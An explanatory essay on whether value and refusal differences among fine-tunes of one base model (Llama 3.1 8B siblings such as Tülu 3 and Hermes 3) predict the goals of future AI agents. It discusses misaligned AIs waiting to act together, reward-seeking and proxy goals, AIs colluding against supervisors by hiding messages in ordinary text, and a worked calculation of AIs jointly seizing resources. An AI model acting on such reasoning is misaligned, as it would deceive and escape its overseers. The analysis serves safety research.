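# Whether differences in the measured values of chat models say anything about the goals of future AI agents

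## What is measured, and what is inferred from it?

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people in conversation. Two chat models can start as the same network and still answer differently. For example, one may refuse a request that the other fulfils, or they may rate national security differently on a values questionnaire. Some people take such differences as evidence that future AI agents with a common origin will not share goals. Others reply that chat answers are poor evidence of what a capable agent would pursue.

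The question matters because people worry about misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those of the people they work for. Whether several misaligned AIs would act together depends partly on whether they share goals, and researchers disagree about whether AIs with a common origin would share them.

### One base model, many descendants

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) explains that developers train a modern language model in two stages. In the first, pre-training, a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a huge body of text, about 15 trillion tokens for Meta's Llama 3.1. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge about language and the world, but it only continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer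 or with more questions like it.

Post-training is everything a developer does to the base model after pretraining. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the network learns to imitate example conversations. Preference training often follows. People or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. The data, the methods and the order of steps make up a recipe, and any model produced by this further training is a fine-tune of the base model.

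Meta published the Llama 3.1 base models in July 2024 alongside its own post-trained versions, named Instruct. Other organisations could then post-train the same base models themselves. Models that share a base but differ in post-training are siblings. The smallest base, 8B (eight billion parameters), has several well-known descendants.

Meta trained its own Instruct model through several rounds of imitation and preference training on human feedback. The Allen Institute for AI developed Tülu 3 and published the whole training recipe. Its researchers fine-tuned the base model on about 939,000 prompts, about 111,000 of which taught it when to refuse (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, *Tülu 3*, 2024). They then ran preference training and finished with reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Nous Research took nearly the opposite approach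 to refusals with Hermes 3. Teknium, Quesnelle and Guang filtered refusals out of the training data and taught the model to follow its instructions exactly and neutrally (*Hermes 3 Technical Report*, 2024). They think guardrails belong in the systems around a model.

*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) lists seven released descendants of this one base, although three of them are successive stages of Tülu 3 and so make up a single line. All of them began with identical parameters. Whatever separates their answers must therefore come from what happened later: either the recipe, or luck in the training run. (Two runs of the same recipe can differ too, because each has its own random starting conditions, its seed.)

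### Three instruments

The value questionnaire comes from psychology. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) describes the revised Portrait Value Questionnaire, which contains 57 short portraits of a person, such as "It is important to him/her that his/her country is secure and stable." Respondents rate how much each person resembles them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". Three portraits measure each of 19 values, and the average of the three ratings is the score for that value.

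To run the test on a language model, researchers put the item and the scale into the prompt and record the answer. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) uses an older, 40-item version. Zhang and Han, whose study is listed in an overview table in *GYROval* (2026), gave a related 57-item survey to 30 models from ten developers and collected more than 50,000 observations.

Some researchers use open questions instead of a fixed scale. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked their models 550 such questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration. They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. A model's "value" on immigration is then three averaged probabilities, one per stance. The researchers count these stances and regard them as signs of a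 latent position behind the answers.

Refusal tests measure which requests a model turns down. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?", and 200 unsafe ones that differ from the harmless ones by small edits. For example, a question about killing a Python process (stopping a running program) is paired with one about killing a person. The team read every response and classed it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Meta's Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless questions with its original system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation, and 14% without it. A refusal rate therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model, so a fair comparison of sibling models has to hold the instructions fixed.

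The remaining method is repeated choice. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as a reply. The outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". Because the order can affect the choice, they presented each pair in both orders. They sampled several replies to estimate the probability that the model would prefer one outcome to the other.

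From these probabilities they worked back to a ranking. Suppose that the worth of outcome i to the model wobbles from one query to the next, around an average uᵢ and with a spread σᵢ, and that the model picks whichever outcome is worth more at that moment. If the wobbles follow independent bell curves, then

P(i over j) = Φ( (uᵢ − uⱼ) / √(σᵢ² + σⱼ²) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts the fraction in the brackets into a probability. When the fraction is 0, the model picks i half the time; at 1 it picks i about 84% of the time, and at 2 about 98%. The probability of choosing i over j therefore rises with uᵢ − uⱼ. Because only this difference matters, adding the same amount to every utility leaves the probabilities unchanged. A computer searches for the utilities and spreads that best reproduce the observed choices, and sorting the outcomes by u gives the ranking.

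No ranking can fit a model's choices if it prefers the parrot to a holiday, the holiday to a new car and the car to the parrot. Mazeika and colleagues found that such cycles became rare in larger models, with a probability below 1% in the largest of the 23 they tested. The method also needs a lot of questions. Their 500 outcomes make 124,750 possible pairs, so they used an algorithm to select the most informative ones. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) covers only 144 scenarios and tested all 10,296 pairs ten times each.

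All three instruments measure expressed values, which are what a model's survey answers, stated preferences and refusals appear to favour. Value variance is how much expressed values differ across a set of models.

### Expressed values and goals

A goal here means an outcome that a system steers towards across varied situations, changing its means when obstacles arise. *General agents contain world models* (2025) similarly treats the simplest goals as desirable states of the world, which an agent achieves by steering its environment into one of them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, use a weaker definition, under which a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps to predict its behavioural tendencies.

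Goals are easiest to see in agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools, memory and feedback from their surroundings. The software that supplies these things is called a scaffold. In one experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a locked door stood between an agent and its target in a small grid world. In every trial, the agent fetched the key, unlocked the door and reached the target. An observer could see, without asking the agent anything, that it had changed its means to get round an obstacle. But the prompt had supplied that goal, whereas the dispute about siblings is over goals that training would leave in a model and that would persist from one task to the next.

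A chat model that, when asked, says it values honesty has an expressed value. Suppose a company runs the same model as an agent and tells it to get a program through its tests by evening. One test keeps failing. The agent could delete that test and report success, but it reports the failure and so fails the task. If it also reports accurately in a sales summary and a laboratory log, and looks for another way to do so whenever a tool or a deadline makes that difficult, then accurate reporting is plausibly one of its goals.

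A model can express a value without having the corresponding goal, since giving the approved answer about honesty requires only familiarity with what people approve of. An agent could also have the goal without expressing the value strongly, so one that never falsifies a report might still get a middling score on an honesty questionnaire. Researchers who study agents sometimes record what agents say separately from what they do. For example, *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested agents that managed simulated share portfolios with competing aims, such as higher profits and lower emissions, and examined their stated goals separately from their actions.

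### The inference in steps

The argument from different answers to different goals has five steps.

1. Siblings differ in their answers.
2. The answers reflect dispositions, that is, stable tendencies to behave in certain ways, though self-reports and behaviour can come apart, as the title of *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) already announces.
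3. The dispositions that a model shows in chat carry over to agents that run on the same model, even though an agent works from quite different inputs and has far more ways to act.
4. Today's agents resemble future ones in the relevant respects, even though developers may train the future ones much harder and on other tasks.
5. So future siblings will not share goals.

The three instruments provide direct evidence for only the opening premise, that siblings differ in their answers. For example, Lambert and colleagues averaged scores on six safety tests, most of them about refusing harmful requests, for the larger, 70-billion-parameter siblings. Tülu 3 scored 88.3, Meta's Instruct scored 76.5 and Hermes 3 scored 57.9, much as one would expect from their recipes.

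Chat models also differ in conversational habits, such as how readily they abandon a moral verdict when a user disagrees. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) used a story whose narrator bakes peanuts into cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. Huang and Cai wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. The probability that the 8B Hermes 3 would abandon the verdict was 0.12 after the neutral remark and 0.94 after the disagreement. For Meta's Instruct model, which was trained from the same base, the probability rose from 0.49 to 0.60.

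The next three steps are claims about generalisation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify two such assumptions behind questionnaire-style tests of safety. The first, "scaffold-generalization", is that a model's responses to written scenarios carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold. The second, "situation-generalization", is that this behaviour extends across the real situations that matter. The argument about siblings depends on both, and also on generalisation over time, because it concerns agents that do not exist yet.

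The inference also requires the differences between models to persist, not just some disposition in each model. Hermes 3 and Tülu 3 might each keep their refusal habits when they run as agents, and so might their successors, but the successors could still pursue the same outcome. Two employees can differ in how readily they turn down a request while both seek the same promotion. To infer different goals from different dispositions, one must also assume that those dispositions are goals, or at least vary with goals, which a refusal rate alone does not establish.

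Similar answers can also be taken as evidence of shared goals. Mazeika and colleagues compared the fitted utilities of many models and found that they grow more alike as models become more capable. They call this "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from overlapping pre-training data. Their comparison includes models from different families, so it is not specifically a test of models from the same family. Inferring from it that capable future agents will have the same goals requires assuming that a model's choices between two options reflect its dispositions, that these dispositions carry over from chat to agents, and that today's agents resemble future ones.

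Inferring similar goals from similar measured values requires the same assumptions as inferring different goals from different values. Someone who dismisses the gap between Hermes 3 and Tülu 3 because chat behaviour is no evidence about agents therefore cannot cite utility convergence as evidence of shared goals. Nor can someone who trusts the gap dismiss the convergence as mere survey data.

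## Why might AIs built from one base model share goals?

The usual argument for shared goals is based on how developers train AI systems, not on surveys. If developers carry out the formative part of training once and reuse the result, any goal it produced could appear in every model built from that result. Two of these models might then pursue the same goal even if their survey answers differed a good deal.

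### Hubinger's argument from reuse

In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that advanced AIs would probably be much alike. The newsletter of MIRI, the research institute where he worked, summarised this as a claim about the first artificial general intelligences (systems that can do most kinds of intellectual work).

Most of Hubinger's reasons were economic. An advanced system costs far more to train than to run, so its developer can afford many copies and will adapt the system to new jobs instead of training another. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that system than to build a competitor. A government might still build its own to avoid depending on a rival state, but failed training runs are so expensive that it would be inclined to copy an approach that had already worked. Developers will also build successors with the first system's help or by fine-tuning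 it. Smaller and more reckless developers will arrive eventually, but he expects the leading systems to be far ahead of theirs by then.

He concluded that the AIs would also be alike in alignment, so either nearly all of them would pursue what people intended or nearly all would not. This matters most if they are misaligned and hiding it. If a misaligned AI expects its successor to have different goals, it has a reason to act early, when people may still catch it. If it expects its successor to have the same goal, it loses little by waiting, and all the AIs can act together later.

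One critic attacked the step from similar construction to similar alignment. The economic reasons suggest that AIs will share algorithms, the critic replied, but developers will fine-tune them on very different data for different jobs, as they were already doing with OpenAI's GPT-3, and alignment may depend heavily on that fine-tuning. (The critic did expect most AIs to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would work to make them so.)

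Another participant in the discussion compared AIs with the fighter planes of the Second World War. The Spitfire, the Messerschmitt 109 and the Zero were all metal-skinned monoplanes with powerful propeller engines, perhaps because rivals quickly drop inferior designs. That is a fair reason to expect AIs to have similar designs, but Spitfires fought against both of the other planes, so the comparison also shows that a common design is weak evidence of common aims.

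### Did the goal form before the siblings parted?

Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do every job its developer needs. After that, he said, further tuning or prompting mainly locates the right job among those the system can already do. He did not expect this "task location" to change the system's ultimate goals.

His reply assumes that the system already has an objective of its own. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger distinguished the loss function, the score that training improves, from the objective that a trained model learns to follow internally. The two can differ. A network that searches for ways to achieve an internal objective is called a mesa-optimizer. When the critic asked what would distinguish future systems from GPT-3, Hubinger answered that they would be fairly coherent mesa-optimizers, though he was quite uncertain.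 The critic doubted that AI systems would become mesa-optimizers. Someone else thought that fine-tuning could produce more or less a different model.

Whether AIs built from one base model share goals depends a lot on when their training diverges. Hubinger counted the fine-tuning that makes a system general as part of the shared training. Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 diverged before that, at the base model. If goals form mainly during reinforcement learning on long tasks, these two models inherited no common goal. Two products that a company fine-tunes from one finished agent are much closer to what Hubinger had in mind. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a near future in which such late divergence is normal, because developers rarely train from scratch and mostly continue training old models.

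AIs built from one base model could still arrive at the same goal separately, even if their training diverges early. Hubinger also expected this, because of inductive biases, the tendencies of a network and its training method to find some solutions more readily than others. He thought that a misaligned goal would usually be a simpler or faster stand-in for the intended one. Such a goal might look random to people but be much the same in every training run. A commenter disagreed, arguing that when training fails to instil the intended objective, the result is probably random, so two misaligned AIs are unlikely to share it.

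A little probability separates the two disagreements. Let s be the chance that a goal forms before two siblings part and then survives in both. If that does not happen, suppose that each sibling independently ends up with goal i with probability pᵢ. Then

P(same goal) = s + (1 − s) · Σ pᵢ²

The sum is the chance that two separate trainings produce the same goal. If inductive biases lead to one goal 90% of the time and to a single alternative the other 10%, the sum is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. If a hundred goals are equally likely, it is 0.01. Hubinger expects both s and the sum to be high. Someone who thinks that failed training gives random goals has a reason to expect a low sum, but not a low s, because training could pick a random goal once, before the siblings' training diverged, and both would then have it. If s is one half, the chance of agreement is 50.5% even with a hundred equally likely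 goals.

*Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random* makes a more recent argument for randomness. A sufficiently capable agent will try to score well in training whatever its goal, because training would change it if it scored poorly. Agents with quite different goals therefore behave identically during training, so the reward cannot select among them. The essay concludes that the goal is a free parameter of the network. It also argues that an early goal would not just stay fixed, because further training reorganises the network and its goals may end up stored somewhere else. If that is right, s is low as well.

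Goals that earn the same reward are not necessarily equally likely to be learned. Kokotajlo describes a small network that researchers trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. "Go to the cheese" and "go to the top right corner, then look for cheese" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Since the reward did not favor either goal, the network presumably learned to go to the corner because that was easier to learn. The formula depends on whether a second training run would produce the same goal. Researchers could test this by repeating the training with new seeds, but a single network cannot show it.

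### Where a goal might come from

Kokotajlo wrote the forecast to accompany *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. The forecast concerns Agent-3, a fictional AI system that does research engineering at roughly human level or better. Its company runs 200,000 copies of it. It is trained mostly on video games, coding problems, computer tasks and records of real research, with automated graders. A small part of the training teaches it to follow a written specification of how it should behave.

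The forecast sets out six hypotheses about the goals that would result. Agent-3 might follow its written specification, or it might follow its developers' intentions where the two conflict. It might also follow a distorted version of either. For example, graders can tell whether it finished a task more easily than whether it was honest about it, so training may instill helpfulness more reliably than honesty. Or Agent-3 might want the reward itself, because training arguably strengthens trying to score well more than any other strategy. The objection is that training also shapes people through reward, and few of them make reward their only aim.

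Under the remaining hypotheses, the agent's goals are proxies or fall into a catch-all category. A proxy is something that correlated with reward during training, like the corner of the maze. An agent trained on thousands of video games, for example, might later be distracted from its work by any counter it could increase. Proxies include "instrumentally convergent" goals, such as knowledge and resources, which help with almost any task and might come to be wanted for their own sake. The catch-all category covers goals absorbed from pre-training text, conclusions from the agent's own moral reasoning, an objective morality that all capable minds would discover, and the simplest goal that motivates good performance in training.

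Kokotajlo and two colleagues separately estimated how likely each kind of goal was to feature prominently in Agent-3's behaviour. Several kinds can feature at once, so each person's estimates add up to more than 100%. The forecast does not discuss which other AIs would have the same goal, but its account of each hypothesis suggests an answer.

| Source of the goal | Three forecasters' estimates | Who would probably share it | What could still divide them |
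|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | 5–40% | Models from one developer, if it trains them on the same document | Different instructions in use; words such as "your operator", which pick out someone different for each agent |
| Developers' intentions | 15–40% | Models from one developer | Staff who disagree, or intentions that change between models |
| Distorted version of either | 40–70% | Models from one developer and one training environment | Graders with different blind spots |
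| Reward | 5–50% | Models from one training environment, if the goal is a high score on its metric | "I get rewarded", which nearly all agents might want, but each for itself |
| Proxies | 50–80%, including convergent goals | Models from one training environment | Different tasks, which make different proxies useful |
| Convergent goals, such as resources | Included in the row above | All capable agents | Competition for the same resources |
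| Pre-training text | 50–90% for the whole catch-all | Models with one base, and perhaps others whose bases learned from similar text | Later training that overrides it |
| Own moral reasoning | Included in the catch-all | Possibly only close copies | Different experiences and starting points |
| Objective morality | Included in the catch-all | All capable agents, if such a morality exists and moves them | Honest mistakes about what it requires |
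| Simplest adequate goal | Included in the catch-all | Models whose networks and training methods have the same biases | A different architecture or training method |

The goal comes directly from the base model only in the row about pre-training text. Kokotajlo cites some evidence for that row from a preliminary experiment, in which a model that had read documents about AIs cheating to obtain reward became more likely to do so itself. It is an open question whether heavy reinforcement learning would remove such an effect, and how much fine-tuned models inherit from their base model needs to be measured.

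In the other rows of the table, a common base usually matters because AIs that share a base also share other things. Successive products of one company may have the same base, specification, graders and tasks, in which case most rows predict shared goals. Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 share only the base. Many arguments about AIs with a common origin fail to distinguish these cases. A difference between Tülu 3 and Hermes 3 is much better evidence about AIs from rival developers than about one company's product line.

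This is more complicated if an agent has several goals. The forecasters gave 40–90% to weighted compromises, in which an agent constantly trades off several goals against each other. AIs built from one base model could share some of those goals and differ in the rest, or share them all and weigh them differently. The forecasters gave 80–90% to if-else compromises, in which the agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and another goal otherwise. Kokotajlo imagines an agent that thinks of itself as faithful to its specification but follows it only in the 5% of circumstances where the document is quite explicit, and otherwise does whatever earns reward.

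A values questionnaire would mostly measure the 5%. Its questions are about honesty, harm and fairness, which specifications tend to cover explicitly. Two siblings with different specifications that had learned the same proxy from similar tasks would answer the questionnaire differently but pursue the same thing in most of their work. Siblings with the same specification could also give matching answers despite having learned different proxies from their tasks.

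Kokotajlo also distinguishes goals, which concern an action's consequences, from principles, which concern its other properties, such as whether it misleads someone or breaks a promise, though he does not think the line is sharp. Refusal tests measure something closer to principles than to goals, which is another reason not to infer a model's goals from its refusal rate.

### Three ways of wanting the same thing

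If one sentence describes what two agents want, whether they are on the same side depends on the kind of goal it describes. They may both want the same state of the world, such as a clean river. Each may want something for itself, such as to keep running. Or they may have different final goals but need the same resources to reach them, such as money or computing power.

An example with two agents, A and B, shows the difference. An archive lends them ten machines for a night, six to A and four to B. A transcribes 3,000 pages per machine and B transcribes 2,000. Someone proposes that B hand its four machines to A.

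| What the agents want | Result for A, before and after | Result for B, before and after | Does B gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same state of the world: as many pages transcribed as possible, by anyone | 26,000 → 30,000 pages | 26,000 → 30,000 pages | Yes |
| Same self-regarding goal: "I run on as many machines as possible" | 6 → 10 machines | 4 → 0 machines | No |
| Same intermediate aim: both want machines, A for English records and B for French ones | 18,000 → 30,000 English pages | 8,000 → 0 French pages | No |

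Only the agents that want the same state of the world have the same interests. B gives up its machines willingly because it does not care which agent does the transcribing. The agents could still argue over whether A is faster, but that would be a disagreement about facts.

When the agents need the same machines for different work, they can trade. If A took all ten and used three of them for French records, B would get 9,000 pages instead of 8,000 and A would get 21,000 instead of 18,000, though B would have to trust A to keep the bargain. But if each agent only wants to run on as many machines as possible itself, no division of the ten can give both agents more.

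Another objection to Hubinger was that people are built very much alike and still fight, and that even identical systems could come into conflict over self-regarding goals. He accepted that AIs would have such goals, if only because their users do. For example, if one copy of a model acts for the buyer of a house and another acts for the seller, and each faithfully wants its own client to do well, one wants a low price and the other a high one. Hubinger thought that exact copies would still cooperate quite effectively, and that bargaining between well-aligned AIs would be much less dangerous than bargaining between people and misaligned AIs. He may be right, but the two copies would still have opposed goals even if they bargained well.

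### When a small difference is enough

Two agents might also want nearly the same state of the world. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined the idea of value fragility, which holds that this is often not enough. On this view, if two agents' values still differ slightly after each has thought them through, and one agent optimises the future very intensely for its own values, the other will find little of value in that future.

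Carlsmith treats the claim that slight differences in values can matter greatly under strong optimisation as a hypothesis that needs a better argument, and much of his discussion is about how strong the optimisation would have to be. The standard example is an AI that wants only paperclips, but its values are much more than slightly different from human ones. He suggests imagining an AI that aims to be helpful, harmless and honest, with a slightly odd idea of each. When it chooses among ordinary options, where the odd and normal standards are correlated, it will mostly act as an AI with the normal ideas would. A far more powerful one could search among extraordinary options, where that correlation breaks down, and find some that are superb by the odd standard and terrible by the normal one.

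Simon Zhuang and colleagues proved something similar in a simple model, which the Alignment Newsletter summarises. People value a set of attributes of the world, an AI's goal includes only some of them, and raising any attribute uses up a limited resource. An AI that maximises its goal drives every omitted attribute down to its minimum, because the resources used there could raise an included one instead. Whether people end up worse off than without the AI depends on further conditions, including that the minimum is low enough and that each attribute brings diminishing returns, so that extra amounts of the included ones cannot make up for the loss.

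If agent A lacks one of agent B's values, how bad A's ideal future is for B depends on how B combines its values. Suppose B values ten things, A values only nine of them, and each would divide 100 units of resources equally among the things it values. B would put 10 units into each, while A would put 11.1 units into each of its nine and nothing into the tenth. If B scores a future by adding the square roots of the ten amounts, its own ideal scores 10 × √10 ≈ 31.6 and A's scores 9 × √11.1 ≈ 30.0, a loss of about 5%. But if B multiplies the ten amounts together, because each good thing is worthless without the others, A's ideal scores zero.

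In both cases, a questionnaire that covered all ten things would show agreement on nine, and one that left out the tenth would show no difference. The Portrait Values Questionnaire scores broad values one at a time, so it could easily miss a narrow difference, and it does not measure how the values combine. If future agents optimise hard and their values are fragile, closely matching survey scores are poor evidence that they would be content with each other's plans.

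There are reasons to doubt both conditions. Carlsmith points out that a capable AI need not be a single-minded maximiser. It might care about how it acts as well as about outcomes, or get 99% of what it wants from a small share of the available resources. Two such agents could have noticeably different goals and still leave each other plenty of resources.

### Allies with different goals

Some people hope to use differences between AIs to make AI safer. If misaligned AIs are misaligned with each other as well as with people, one could supervise another and would have no motive to hide the other's misbehavior. Differences in how chat models built from the same base model answer surveys seem to support this hope.

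Allies do not need a common goal. Colonial powers that hated each other still cooperated against the people whose land they wanted. One explanation is that the powers could negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the people they were exploiting. Advanced AIs might likewise negotiate with each other faster and more often than with their supervisors, for instance by hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. They might even jointly build a successor that pursues a weighted sum of their goals.

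Whether two AIs gain by allying depends on what each could get otherwise. Suppose each values full control of some resource at 100 and cooperating with people at 20. Alone, an AI has a 10% chance of seizing the resource and gets nothing if it fails, so an attempt is worth 10 to it, less than cooperating with people. Together, the two have a 60% chance and would split the resource equally, so an attempt is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30 to each. That is more than 20, even though their goals have nothing in common. If seizing the resource took ten AIs, each would get at most 10, and cooperating with people would again be the better choice.

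As Carlsmith discusses, this calculation changes if an AI's values are fragile, because a future that people shape for themselves may then be worth almost nothing to it. The 20 falls towards zero, and even a tenth share becomes worth fighting for. But each AI would place just as little value on what its partners did with their shares, so it would insist on a firm division in advance.

Such divisions can fail. Jesse Clifton, whose work the Alignment Newsletter summarises, considered two developers with different goals who deploy agents to act for them. Even if the developers first agree on a fair compromise and let their agents punish departures from it, each agent may adopt a strategy that makes sense only if the other has adopted a matching one. If the strategies do not match, the results can be arbitrarily bad for both. Agents that start from different beliefs can also misjudge each other,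 which is especially dangerous when one of them makes threats.

Agents built from one base model could find it easier to reach a bargain even without a common goal, because they may start with similar beliefs, similar ideas of a fair split and similar ways of predicting a partner. They may also find it easier to check each other's commitments, though that would make their threats more credible as well as their promises. Developers could undo part of this by tuning each agent separately to bargain for its own client, but nobody knows how different such tuning would make the agents.

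## How much do fine-tunes of one base model differ?

Researchers can measure how much a fine-tuned model inherits from its base, at least for opinions, refusals and conversational habits. Some compare models fine-tuned from the same base. Others apply the same post-training to different bases and look for traits that persist from each base. Models fine-tuned from the same base differ a good deal in how they refuse, hedge and give way to users. The base still has an effect, though often a modest one, and its size depends on the trait and the kind of post-training.

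### Where siblings give way to a user

The peanut-cookie story comes from Huang and Cai's study of sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user who offers no new evidence. Hermes 3 abandoned its verdict on that story under pressure, while Meta's Instruct model changed its verdict only a little. The study used 240 moral stories to test 741 checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved during training. The checkpoints came from 30 lineages, or training paths that end in a released model, and 504 of the checkpoints date from pre-training.

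Each trial followed the pattern of the peanut example, except that in some the user only challenged the verdict, for example by asking "Are you sure?", instead of stating the opposite opinion. Models sometimes abandon a verdict even after a neutral remark, so Huang and Cai measured how much more likely models were to abandon it under pressure than after such a remark.

The amount of yielding is the average of this effect over all 240 stories. The item map is the list of the individual effects and shows which stories a model yields on. Suppose model A always yields on 60 of the stories and never on the rest, while model B does the same with a different 60. The amount is 0.25 for both, but someone who knew every story A yields on would know nothing useful about which ones B yields on.

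Siblings differ moderately in how much an opposing opinion sways them. On a second set of items, 240 factual claims, an opposing opinion raised the probability that a model would abandon its verdict by 0.06 for the 8B Llama base, 0.12 for Tülu 3, 0.22 for Meta's Instruct and 0.25 for Hermes 3. Those conversations used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels. In the models' own chat format, the increases were 0.23 for Tülu 3, 0.37 for Instruct and 0.31 for Hermes 3, so which sibling is the most sycophantic depends on the formatting. Whether post-training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on the size of the model, since at 70 billion parameters, with plain labels, all three siblings gave way less than their base did. Across 29 lineages, the median size of the change from base to released model was 0.11, with increases in some lineages and decreases in others.

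The item maps differ much more. To measure this, Huang and Cai tried to predict a released model's map from another checkpoint. They began with only that checkpoint's answers without pressure, because two maps can match simply because both models waver on the same stories anyway. Then they added the checkpoint's own map and worked out how much of the remaining error it removed:

I = 1 − (squared error with the map) / (squared error without the map)

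They computed both errors on stories not used to fit the prediction. A score of 1 means the map removes all the remaining error, and 0 means it removes none of it. Below are the ranges for six released models: two sizes of Tülu 3 and four versions of OLMo 3, another family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Checkpoint used for the prediction | Opposing opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
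| The same model after preference training | 0.85 to 0.98 | 0.73 to 0.95 |
| The same model after supervised fine-tuning | 0.41 to 0.92 | 0.35 to 0.78 |
| The best sibling | 0.11 to 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.25 |
| The base model | at most 0.15 | at most 0.08 |

The high scores after preference training are not very surprising, since only a final round of reinforcement learning separates those checkpoints from the released models. But even the best sibling removes less than half of the remaining error, and for five of the six models it removes less than a quarter. The base removes hardly any. So two models with the same base give way on largely different questions, and the base is of little use in predicting which ones.

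The peanut story is an extreme example of this. Huang and Cai chose the story with the largest difference in effect among those that ranked in the top third for one sibling model and the bottom third for another. For most stories, the difference between the two models is much smaller.

Fine-tunes of one base model also have more in common than the prediction scores suggest, because the method first removes whatever the unpressured answers can predict. A released model's own unpressured answers typically account for about 71% of the variation across moral stories in how it responds to an opposing opinion. The unpressured answers of pre-training checkpoints could sometimes predict 30–45% of that variation on their own. Fine-tunes therefore seem to inherit from their base some information about which questions are close calls.

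A more practical test, which leaves this shared part in, is whether another model can help an auditor find the fifth of the stories on which Tülu 3 70B gives way most. A sibling identified 50% of these stories, which is much better than the 20% expected from random choice but well short of the 90% identified by the model's own preference-training checkpoint.

The study does not show how much two runs of the same training recipe would differ. Its error margins account for the choice of stories but not for variation between training runs, so some of the gap between fine-tunes of one base model could be due to chance.

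### Hedging with the same partner

Hedging, or softening a claim, is easier to count. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined it in replies to posts from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. One model replied to each post, and a second model replied to the first. The study used four descendants of the 8B Llama base in every possible pairing, with 100,000 posts for each pair. Two are successive stages of Tülu 3. The only one not discussed above is DeepSeek's R1-Distill, which was trained to imitate the output of a larger reasoning model.

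The table shows how often the second model hedged in the last paragraph of its reply. Each row is a second model, and each column is the partner it replied to.

| Second model | Replying to Meta's Instruct | Replying to Tülu 3 after preference training | Replying to Tülu 3, final | Replying to R1-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Instruct | 40% | 34% | 35% | 40% |
| Tülu 3 after preference training | 28% | 21% | 24% | 20% |
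| Tülu 3, final | 29% | 21% | 23% | 22% |
| R1-Distill | 20% | 16% | 16% | 34% |

When all four fine-tunes replied to Meta's Instruct, Meta's Instruct itself hedged twice as often as R1-Distill. The hedging rates of the two Tülu 3 stages differed by no more than two percentage points with any partner, so the last stage of that recipe hardly affected hedging.

How often a model hedges also depends on which model it is replying to. R1-Distill hedged in 34% of its replies to another copy of itself and in only 16% of its replies to Tülu 3. It hedged less than any of its siblings when replying to Instruct, but more than either stage of Tülu 3 when replying to its own copy, so a single hedging score for each sibling would miss these differences.

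The detector is crude. It looks for 18 verbal cues, so a model that softens its claims in other words will seem blunter than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a language model acting as judge, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.70 on conversations among ordinary chat models from four families, but only 0.38 on the conversations among the Llama siblings. Because every model replied to the same posts, comparing them cancels out errors that affect all of them equally, but not errors peculiar to one training recipe. R1-Distill, with its unusual training, is an obvious candidate for such an error. The table is good evidence that the siblings write differently, but weaker evidence about how confident each of them sounds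 to a reader.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the post-training recipe affects how a model converses more than its model family does. R1-Distill's hedging shifted by 18 percentage points, more than any hedging gap they found among four chat models from different families. But they had chosen those four for their similar post-training, while R1-Distill was trained very differently from the other fine-tunes of its base model. The comparison therefore shows only that a big change of recipe can matter more than a change of family when recipes are similar.

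### Which training moves opinions?

A model's opinions seem to come mostly from imitation. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models (Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba) on one of two popular datasets and tracked the models' stances during training. The datasets were WildChat, which contains real conversations between people and a chatbot, and Alpaca, a synthetic collection of tasks and answers.

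On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the 3B Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, and this shift was nearly complete after about 9% of the training steps. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised that probability by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These results resemble the training data. On the topics the researchers tested, 72% of the WildChat examples they sampled were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. People assembled both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody chose the different opinions that the two fine-tunes acquired.

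Preference training on two standard datasets changed the stances much less. Bhatia and colleagues call the change minimal, which is a little strong, since one of their three methods raised support on climate change by 0.27. They say the change was small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly take the same position and differ in style or length.

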